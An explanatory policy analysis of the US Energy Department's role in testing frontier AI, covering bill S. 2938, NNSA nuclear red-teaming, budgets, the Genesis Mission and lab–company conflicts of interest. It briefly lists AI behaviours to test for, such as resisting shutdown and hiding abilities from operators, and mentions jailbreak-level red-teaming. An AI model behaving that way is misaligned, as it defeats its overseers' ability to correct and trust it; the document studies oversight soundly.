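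A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use, including by taking steps to start training one. The bill does not define "substantially", so a small firm that downloads a very large open-weight model and retrains it might have to take part in the programme. Publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) counts as deployment. A company that uses a model only internally is not deploying it, but would still have to join the programme and hand over what DOE asked for.

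### What they would hand over

Developers would have to give the Secretary, on request, a system's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training. A laboratory could use the weights to test retrained versions of a model as well as the original, and could search the training data for sensitive documents. But the bill has no rules on how DOE should store this material or when to delete it. A collection of the leading companies' weights would be an exceptionally valuable target for foreign spies, even though the department has long experience of guarding secrets.

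A company that refused to take part, withheld material or deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* suggests this would hurt even the largest companies. A firm with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue might be able to pay the minimum, but the bill sets no maximum.

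### What DOE would test

DOE would have 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Its tests, some of them classified, would collect data on how likely each system is to cause or attempt an "adverse AI incident". The bill lists five kinds:

- loss of control, for example when a system resists being shut down
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will use the system as a weapon
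- a threat to critical infrastructure
- scheming, such as hiding its abilities from the people who run it
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"

The laboratories are well prepared for the work on weapons and infrastructure. They have less of an advantage on loss of control, where the 2024 agreement with the Commerce Department had given Commerce the lead in unclassified testing. A weapons laboratory probably could not test a model's effect on jobs before its release, since that effect depends on how employers use the model.

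Some of the definitions are also very broad. Loss of control, for example, includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this definition would cover a chatbot that writes 120 words when asked for 100. DOE would have to separate trivial failures from serious ones for its figures to be useful.

The red-teamers would need skills comparable to those of "sophisticated malicious actors", and their methods would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks DOE expected people to use in practice. Where feasible, outsiders would also carry out classified assessments. Each company would receive a formal report on the risks the testers found.

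The bill doesn't set a pass mark. A developer may deploy a model if it participates and supplies the requested material, and no clause lets the Secretary block a model because of its results. A company could apparently release a model soon after receiving an alarming report on it. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes the process as "testing and approval", and Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* refers to "required safety criteria", but the bill is weaker than either description.

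DOE might still be able to stop a release by delaying it. The bill does not define participation or give the testers a deadline, so a Secretary could argue that a company has not fully participated until the tests are over. Reason reports that Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". That would be a fair description if the courts accepted the Secretary's argument. The first 90 days would be particularly awkward, because the ban on deployment appears to begin at enactment, when there might not yet be a programme to join.

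The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of enactment, DOE would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results, and then update it every year. The plan would cover licensing, the monitoring of AI chips and cloud computing, and whether the government needs a new agency. Hawley and Blumenthal therefore seem to have seen DOE's role as partly temporary.

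DOE would also have to draw up options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The idea reappeared in a draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) criticises that draft for, among other things, directing DOE to study nationalisation.

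### The case for choosing DOE

The bill's supporters mostly argued for compulsory testing in general, and their arguments depend little on which department does it. Blumenthal said that a "federal entity" should look for threats to infrastructure, jobs and civil liberties. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill as a serious attempt at transparency and accountability, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a commentary, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), that welcomed the bill as a foundation for governing AI and keeping up with its progress.

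Senator Ben Ray Luján had made a more specific argument for DOE in support of an earlier bill. His office's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act* says that DOE, through its laboratories, has the government's strongest technical expertise in AI, and that no other agency has the computers and data to build and test advanced systems. Luján represents New Mexico, home of Los Alamos and Sandia, so he had a local interest in making this argument.

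DOE's computers are a weaker argument for testing models there than for building them there, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. DOE's access to Restricted Data and its secure test sites are better reasons for it to do the testing.

### The case against

Ball criticized the mandate itself, and his criticism would apply equally if another department did the testing. Biometric Update comes closer to objecting to DOE's role, predicting that civil-liberties advocates and industry would question giving such power to an energy agency instead of a new independent commission.

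DOE has some regulatory experience, such as setting efficiency standards for appliances and authorising exports of natural gas. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors, because Congress decided in 1974 that one body should not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both, and the side that did research and built weapons later became part of DOE.

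Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy would have a similar double role, judging models from some of the same AI companies that support the Genesis Mission, which the Secretary already runs. The senators could hardly have foreseen this, because Trump launched Genesis eight weeks after they introduced the bill. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute has repeatedly warned, in a broader context, that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy. A regulator that relies on those companies for computing and models would be especially exposed to that risk.

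The bill authorises no money and does not mention the national laboratories, so DOE would have to take experts from other work. Ninety days is also very little time. Biden's 2024 memorandum allowed NNSA 120 days to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks alone.

Another difficulty is that the bill requires reports only to the companies and to Congress, although Blumenthal said it would give the public the information it needs to benefit from AI and avoid its pitfalls. Nobody could safely publish detailed results about nuclear weapons, but there is much less reason to hide a finding that a model deceives its users. The bill could easily have included a duty to publish unclassified results.

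Daniel Ho, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says testing before release "is not enough" wherever it takes place, and he wants companies to also report harmful incidents after release. S. 2938 would have DOE update its plan every year but would not set up a reporting system, so it could easily miss problems that appear only when millions of people use a model.

On balance, the case for DOE as a tester is much stronger than the case for DOE as a regulator. Congress could have the laboratories do the nuclear-related testing and let another department decide which models need testing and what happens to those that do badly.

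### The TEST AI Act

Luján's bill, first introduced in 2023, would have directed NIST to sign an agreement with DOE and set up testbeds jointly, including classified ones where necessary. NIST would have contributed its experience of managing AI risks, and DOE its experts and computers. The testbeds were meant to make commercial and government AI more reliable and to help prevent misuse.

Luján's office doesn't mention any requirement that companies use them or any fine for those that don't. That probably made the bill easier to support. Its cosponsors were Senators Durbin, Thune, Risch and Blackburn, and every sponsor except Thune represented a state with a DOE laboratory.

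Congress did not pass it, but DOE and Commerce arranged something similar, though less permanent, in their agreement of August 2024.

### The bills of late 2026

By December 2026, the main proposals in Congress had moved away from DOE. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Who would test | Could the government block a release? |
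|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | DOE | DOE, with outside assessors where feasible | Only if the developer did not comply |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Commerce | Independent verification organisations | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | Independent verification organisations | Yes, because every release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce | Government evaluators working inside companies | Yes, if the model is unacceptably dangerous |

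Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version had both Republican and Democratic sponsors when Jay Obernolte's office announced it in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for advanced models.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released on 2 December. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, it would require companies to report incidents, the kind of measure Ho had asked for. Most of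 its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, whereas S. 2938 would give DOE 90 days.

Hashim and colleagues mention no role for DOE or its laboratories in any of the three, though their comparison is brief and could have left out a supporting role. A Commerce regulator would still need DOE to test a model seriously for nuclear risks, so the laboratories would probably keep that work. But Commerce would hold the legal right to obtain the model, and DOE would see only what Commerce passed on.

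*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a clearer job for the laboratories. They would work with NIST and the defence, intelligence and health agencies on a scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The scale would be modelled on how DOE classifies its own nuclear facilities, by whether an accident could cause serious harm beyond the site, across the site or only close to the source. The agencies would have six months to publish the AI scale, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check the safeguards. This would use the laboratories' expertise without making DOE the regulator.

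### Where S. 2938 stands

Senators introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no further action by June 2026, and there is no sign that the bill has moved since. It had only two cosponsors, Blumenthal and a Republican from Tennessee.

The choice of the Commerce Committee did not help the bill's chances, because its members would be giving a large new power to a department outside their control. The committee oversees NIST, while a different committee oversees DOE. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published her own plan in October 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says that NIST should write the safety standards in coordination with other agencies, and that an independent audit should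 come before any release.

Her plan could still include the laboratories. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said that tests involving nuclear or biological weapons might need "national security expertise", while outside testers might be suited to checking whether AI agents deceive their operators. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January, which would put Cantwell in line to chair the committee again and could give her more influence.

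S. 2938 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Hawley and Blumenthal will still be in the Senate and could reintroduce it.

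## Did the agenda move from testing to building?

The main AI bills of late 2026 would make Commerce the regulator of frontier models, while a presidential order directs DOE to build an AI platform for science. DOE therefore appears to have moved from testing to building. It may have cut its testing, or it may have kept testing as before and added a great deal of building.

Suppose a laboratory has two people testing AI systems and ten building them, then hires 90 more builders. Testers fall from a sixth of the staff to about a fiftieth, but they can still test as many systems as before. Whether that is enough depends on how many more systems there are to test.

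### Seven cases, five measures

| Case | Legal duties | Money | Offices and staff | Published results | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests of Claude | NNSA had to test frontier models from October 2024 to June 2026 | No separate figure | NNSA's nuclear threat experts, number not public | Scores for the classifier, none for the red-teaming | Nuclear risk |
| Los Alamos and OpenAI | None specific to the study | The laboratory's own research fund | Four authors | A pilot with ten participants | Safety at first, later science as well |
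| Federal testing taskforce | None, only a voluntary agreement | Each department pays its own costs | Ten DOE laboratories | None credited to DOE | National security testing |
| Research on AI weaknesses | None since January 2025 | Discretionary funds and the energy cybersecurity budget | Teams at Argonne, Livermore, Oak Ridge and elsewhere | Several papers, few on harmful use | "Evaluation", mostly of usefulness or robustness |
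| FASST | A bill would have required a risk programme | $12 billion in the bill's first version, none enacted | An office that DOE renamed in 2025 | None | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI |
| Genesis Mission | Six dated tasks, none on dangerous abilities | $293 million for the main call, $1.2 billion requested for the office in charge | A new AI and quantum office | Project lists and some demonstrations | Discovery, and the platform's security |
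| Senate bill S. 2938 | Would make testing compulsory | None authorised | None specified | None | Risk evaluation |

The clearest change is in DOE's legal duties. Biden gave the department deadlines for testing AI models. Trump rescinded those instructions and set deadlines for computers, data and robots instead. But these duties are a poor guide to what the department does, because NNSA started testing Claude six months before Biden directed it to test frontier models in a memorandum, and it could have continued after Trump rescinded that memorandum.

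The changes in DOE's offices also affected testing less than they seem to. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* lists the AI and quantum office among three new ones under the department's science chief. An older office, for which DOE requested $5 million in 2024, coordinated AI under Biden. It did not test commercial models itself, so DOE lost no testers by renaming it.

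The experts who test AI for nuclear risks work for NNSA and the laboratories it funds. In its budget requests for 2025, 2026 and 2027, NNSA promised to "develop and retain" nuclear experts who can assess AI, but did not say how many it had. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* notes that some members of Congress have discussed proposed cuts to NNSA's nonproliferation budget and staff. It is unclear whether those cuts would affect AI testing.

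NNSA is also looking for AI builders. A week after the Genesis order, it asked "innovators" for ideas on using AI in its critical operations, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Requests Information On AI capabilities In National Security*.

Published results reveal little about whether NNSA's testing of AI models for nuclear risks has increased or declined, because the agency kept its findings secret from the start. The public record might look much the same if NNSA had stopped all its tests in 2025.

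### What NNSA asked for

NNSA pays for its AI tests through Nuclear Threat Science, a programme that mainly studies home-made nuclear bombs and lost or stolen foreign weapons. The best public figure for the tests is in the Department of Energy's *FY 2025 Congressional Justification* (2024), its detailed budget request to Congress. (American fiscal years start in October, so fiscal year 2025 began in October 2024.)

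NNSA requested $153.2 million for the programme, $12.2 million more than it received in 2023, and attributed the whole increase to red-teaming language models. The red team would study how open-source and commercial models might help a terrorist group or a state develop a nuclear weapon. NNSA also planned to write benchmarks and obtain classified cloud computing. It wanted a repeatable test that "policymakers and regulators" could use to judge how much dangerous information a model might spread.

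| Fiscal year | Requested for Nuclear Threat Science | Provided by Congress | NNSA's plan for its AI testing framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $153.2 million | $148.0 million | "Implement" it |
| 2026 | $190.5 million | $148.0 million | "Maintain" it |
| 2027 | $200.1 million | Not settled | "Advance" it |

Congress did not provide the full increase. The programme's 2025 budget was $7.0 million above the 2023 level, and almost all of that rise came in 2024. NNSA may still have spent $12.2 million on red-teaming by taking money from other work in the programme, or it may have spent much less.

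The later requests are harder to interpret because AI is only one of several reasons for the increases. In the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), NNSA wanted Nuclear Threat Science to start a programme of weapons assessments for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The reasons in the department's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* include studies of new reactors, experiments on nuclear materials and better predictions of foreign threats. NNSA also wanted to find out whether AI tools, combined with publicly available computer codes, could weaken the rules that protect nuclear secrets. Neither request gives a separate sum for testing AI models.

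The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which collects AI spending from across the department, puts AI work in NNSA's nonproliferation budget at $51.5 million for 2026. That covers both the testing framework and AI that helps detect foreign weapons programmes, so the testing presumably cost a good deal less. The figure is a rough upper limit only on the testing money that DOE counts under this heading. A classified budget could pay for more tests, and a company that prepares its own model for testing may bear some of the cost.

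Without a separate figure, outsiders cannot tell whether spending on nuclear tests of AI models rose or fell after Biden left office, how much it costs to test one model, or whether NNSA can afford to test every leading model. The budget for Nuclear Threat Science could stay flat while the red team grew, or even if there were no red team.

### The money for building

DOE's totals for AI are much easier to follow.

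| AI funding, in millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA nonproliferation, including AI testing | 47.9 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| NNSA nuclear weapons work | 118.3 | 219.8 | 161.6 |
| Energy cybersecurity office, including grid testbeds | 33.5 | 25.5 | 17.8 |
| Office of Science | 274.0 | 372.7 | 370.4 |
| New AI and quantum office | – | – | 1,200.0 |
| All DOE, including offices not listed here | 769.0 | 888.9 | 1,969.0 |

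The request for the new office, which would fund both Genesis and new supercomputers, is about 23 times the whole nonproliferation line. Only part of that line funds testing AI for nuclear risks, so the gap between building and testing is even wider. If Congress approved the full request, the nonproliferation line would still grow by $4.5 million between 2025 and 2027, although its share of DOE's AI funding would fall from about 6% to less than 3%.

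The 2027 figures are also only a request, and both chambers of Congress have rejected the $1.2 billion for the new office. Without that office, DOE's AI request is $769 million, less than the 2026 total. The AI funding that Congress has already provided rose by a smaller amount, 36% from 2025 to 2026, excluding ARPA-E, DOE's agency for high-risk energy research. ARPA-E accounted for $117.5 million of the 2025 total but had no figure yet for 2026.

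Much of the $1.2 billion would not have been extra money for science either. FedScoop reports that the same request would cut the Office of Science by 13%, or roughly $1.1 billion, to $7.1 billion. According to the House Science Committee, total funding for all programmes under the science chief would rise by only $116 million. Some of the new office's budget would go on running supercomputers at the laboratories, so DOE may partly have been moving existing costs between offices.

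Supercomputers cost far more than tests, so even a large gap in spending doesn't show that DOE neglects testing. It would be better to compare what DOE spends on testing with what adequate testing would cost, but neither figure is public.

The energy cybersecurity office's AI funding is the only testing-related budget line that clearly falls, and it would drop by 47% between 2025 and 2027. It pays for Livermore's testbeds, which mainly test AI for the power grid, and for other work on protecting energy systems. The Department of Energy says funding for the programme that includes the testbeds is only slightly lower than in 2025, and it plans to keep investing in them. The office launched its second testbed in July 2026, after the budget request, so the number of testbeds has not yet fallen.

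### How DOE's language changed

One of the four parts of DOE's 2024 FASST proposal had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title, but only one sentence under that title was about safety. The Genesis order of November 2025 has no such title. Its safeguards mainly protect the platform from theft and tampering, and the testing mentioned in its statement of purpose is of scientific hypotheses.

DOE's AI strategy of October 2025 suggests that testing did not decline steadily. Although it was issued under Trump, the strategy describes dangerous-capability testing more plainly than the FASST roadmap did. Under "Threat Assessment", the department reports that NNSA has developed red-teaming to find out how a model could help someone with a "nascent" nuclear weapons effort. It also lists research on assessing the nuclear risks of AI systems.

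Most of the testing in the strategy is of another kind. DOE wants secure facilities for "rigorous validation and verification", which means checking that a model works as intended. NNSA has published a method, the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, for judging how reliable AI is when mistakes have serious consequences. The strategy presents the laboratories' "AI Jam Sessions" as a way to speed up adoption of companies' models, although the laboratories had announced the first big session partly as an evaluation.

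NNSA's budget requests give a better comparison, because the same agency describes the same work each year. In 2024, it described an "AI Red Teaming capability" that would support Biden's executive order. In the next request, published after Trump had revoked the order, NNSA kept most of the sentence but removed the mention of the order and the words "Red Teaming". It kept the plan to assess how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability. Elsewhere in that request, it promised timely evaluations of frontier models "at appropriate classification levels". The 2027 request repeats that promise.

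Agencies choose words that will appeal to the current president. NNSA probably did so here, since it dropped the words Biden's officials had favoured but kept the work. DOE's later switch from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" is another reason to give wording less weight than funding or legal duties.

### Was building always ahead?

The argument that DOE tilted toward building is based on changes in its duties and funding. NNSA lost its public instruction to test, while DOE gained a large AI programme with its own order, deadlines and yearly report. Senior officials have limited time and are likely to spend it on tasks with deadlines.

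One could argue, however, that building was always the larger part of DOE's AI work. The Department of Energy's *FY 2025 Budget in Brief* (2024) came out in March 2024, before DOE had announced FASST and ten months before Biden left office. In it, DOE requested $455 million to advance AI and develop foundation models for science, energy and national security. It mentioned safety at the end of a sentence about research, as something to assure during that work. The $12.2 million increase for NNSA's red-teaming equaled less than 3% of the $455 million.

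Testing was also a small part of NNSA's work. Two of the agency's leaders, testifying to a Senate committee in May 2024, mentioned red-teaming AI models at the end of a list that included space sensors, nuclear smuggling and export controls (Hruby and Adams, 2024). Testing was a small part of FASST too, since nearly all of it concerned data, computing, models and their uses.

The best reply is that spending is the wrong measure of an agenda, because a president can order tests cheaply. Biden did so, and his instructions made testing a priority for DOE even though building cost more. On that view, FASST was a science proposal separate from the testing mandate, and under Trump the mandate ended while the science programme grew.

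Both arguments are largely right, because one concerns spending and the other concerns presidential instructions. DOE planned to spend far more on building than on testing under both presidents, so Genesis did not reverse DOE's spending priorities. The presidential instructions did shift from testing toward building. Neither fact shows that NNSA now tests fewer models.

There is reasonably good evidence that testing of AI models for nuclear risks did not fall sharply up to spring 2026. NNSA asked for more money for the programme each year, kept the testing framework in its plans and still listed evaluations of frontier models among its priorities. There is no evidence for the period after that. Trump's order against Anthropic in February 2026 may have stopped the tests of Claude, and the formal duty to test ended in June. DOE's next budget request, due in February 2027, will be the first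 written without that duty. If NNSA again asks to continue the framework, the work has probably survived. If the request omits the framework, NNSA may have ended it or may just have stopped describing it in public.

Testing could fall short even if NNSA does as much of it as before. Suppose NNSA can thoroughly test 12 models a year and companies release 12 that need it. If companies later release 36 such models a year, NNSA can test only a third of them with the same budget and staff. Genesis could add to the demand, because some of the biology models DOE is building may also need testing.

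The comparison also leaves out testing elsewhere in government. Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA a formal role in testing AI for cyber capabilities three days before NNSA lost its nuclear duty. The government therefore did not give up on testing frontier models in June 2026, but DOE's part in the public instructions became much smaller.

### Building models in order to test them

Building AI models may support testing rather than replace it. In its 2025 strategy, the Department of Energy called its own AI models for nuclear nonproliferation critical for assessing companies' models. Supporters of FASST could make a similar argument, since DOE had expected to learn how AI systems behave by training large ones itself.

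A laboratory's own model could help with testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NNSA asks a commercial model 10,000 questions about weapons, and a cleared expert needs five minutes to mark each answer. Marking them all would take about 833 hours. If a laboratory trained a small model on classified papers to pick out the 200 answers closest to real secrets, the expert could mark those in about 17 hours. She would also have to check a random sample of the rest, because the small model might miss a dangerous answer that used unfamiliar words.

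A laboratory could also retrain a downloadable model on classified weapons data and give it the same questions. Its score would show roughly what a model with access to that data could do. If a commercial model scored nearly as well, NNSA would have good reason to worry.

But NNSA tested Claude in 2024 without building a comparable model. When the agency told Congress what its red team needed, it listed experts, benchmarks and classified computing, and did not ask to train a frontier model. The Los Alamos biology study needed only a laboratory bench and ten volunteers. The argument therefore supports building some specialised models and a secure place to run them. It is much weaker support for the rest of Genesis, because a model that finds better battery materials will not help evaluators judge whether a chatbot can give out dangerous information about nuclear weapons.

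A stronger argument for building models is that it helps keep good staff. People who have trained large models are more likely to notice when a company's model is hiding an ability or when a test has been too easy. Few of them would take a job that consisted only of grading models' answers. DOE would get this benefit only if the people who build its models also test companies' models, and the Genesis order does nothing to ensure that they do.

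### Sharing networks with companies

Building brings the laboratories closer to AI companies, and that creates security risks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published an analysis of these risks by Jacob Wentz, a research intern, titled *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. According to the analysis, companies are running short of good training data, and the laboratories can offer them decades of scientific records and new data from simulations that few others could run. In return, the laboratories get AI that can help design their next experiments.

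Wentz worries most that adding partners gives attackers more ways in. The laboratories keep weapons data on networks with no outside connection, though he warns that even these can be attacked. Much of the joint work happens on less restricted systems. A spy who could not break into Los Alamos might steal the same scientific data from a company or university with weaker security. He cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to reach valuable data.

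He also describes how commercial spying could turn into a nuclear crisis. Suppose a foreign agency breaks into a shared system at a weapons laboratory to steal an AI company's model. American officials see an intruder close to nuclear work and cannot tell what the intruder wanted. They might treat the break-in as preparation for an attack on the nuclear arsenal and respond much more forcefully than they would to the theft of a trade secret. Wentz thinks the prospect of such a response could deter some attackers but would make any attack that did happen more dangerous.

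Testing carries some of the same risk, because a laboratory may hold a copy of a company's unreleased model. But the growth of building probably adds more risk than testing does, because a scientific partnership connects many people and datasets for years, while a test can run on one isolated system for a few weeks.

Wentz sees real benefits for defence in the laboratories working with the companies, such as finding faults in ageing warheads and detecting cyberattacks sooner, and CSIS does not advise against such work. He wants Congress to renew the law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and the government to treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure. He also recommends strict identity checks for the American Science Cloud, with the most sensitive data kept inside the laboratories. The Genesis order required DOE to vet everyone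 who wants access to its platform, but vetting is less effective against someone with an approved user's stolen key than against impostors.

### Can a laboratory judge its own supplier?

Closer ties could also make the laboratories less willing to criticise a company's model. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute has warned about the largest companies' influence on federal AI policy in general. Her argument applies fairly strongly to DOE, because Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer, and companies and other partners have promised Genesis $2.5 billion in support.

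If a laboratory's scientists depend on a company's model for their own research, that dependence could influence the laboratory's safety tests of the company's models even if nobody falsifies a score. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to three of 50 questions. The testers must decide whether to call the risk low or moderate, whether to spend another month looking for worse answers, and how firmly to ask for changes. These decisions all involve judgement, and the laboratory's managers would have a reason to prefer the milder choice each time. Results of tests for nuclear risks are secret, so few outsiders could notice a pattern of lenient decisions.

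The laboratories' finances are the best reason to doubt that AI companies have much power over them. In its 2025 request, the Department of Energy sought $428 million for Los Alamos from the nonproliferation budget alone. A laboratory with that much government money can risk a dispute with an AI supplier. The companies also want things from the laboratories, including data and a reputation for being safe enough for nuclear work, and a laboratory that has a dispute with one company can switch to another.

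Los Alamos has also published criticism of its partner OpenAI, including, in its biology study, criticism of the company's voice and video system. But those faults were harmless and the product was old. A finding that could delay a new model's release would be a much harder test of the laboratory's independence.

The most obvious interference so far came from the government. Trump's order against Anthropic made no exception for safety tests, even though the dispute behind it had nothing to do with NNSA's findings. Even a laboratory that didn't depend on any company would have had to obey the order.

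DOE could reduce both risks without ending the partnerships. It could assign staff with no role in a company's partnership to grade that company's models, and ask a second laboratory with a different supplier to repeat some of the tests. To protect testers from political pressure, Congress could require DOE to keep testing a model even after the government stops buying it. DOE could also publish, without revealing nuclear secrets, how many models it tests each year and how many it asks companies to change.
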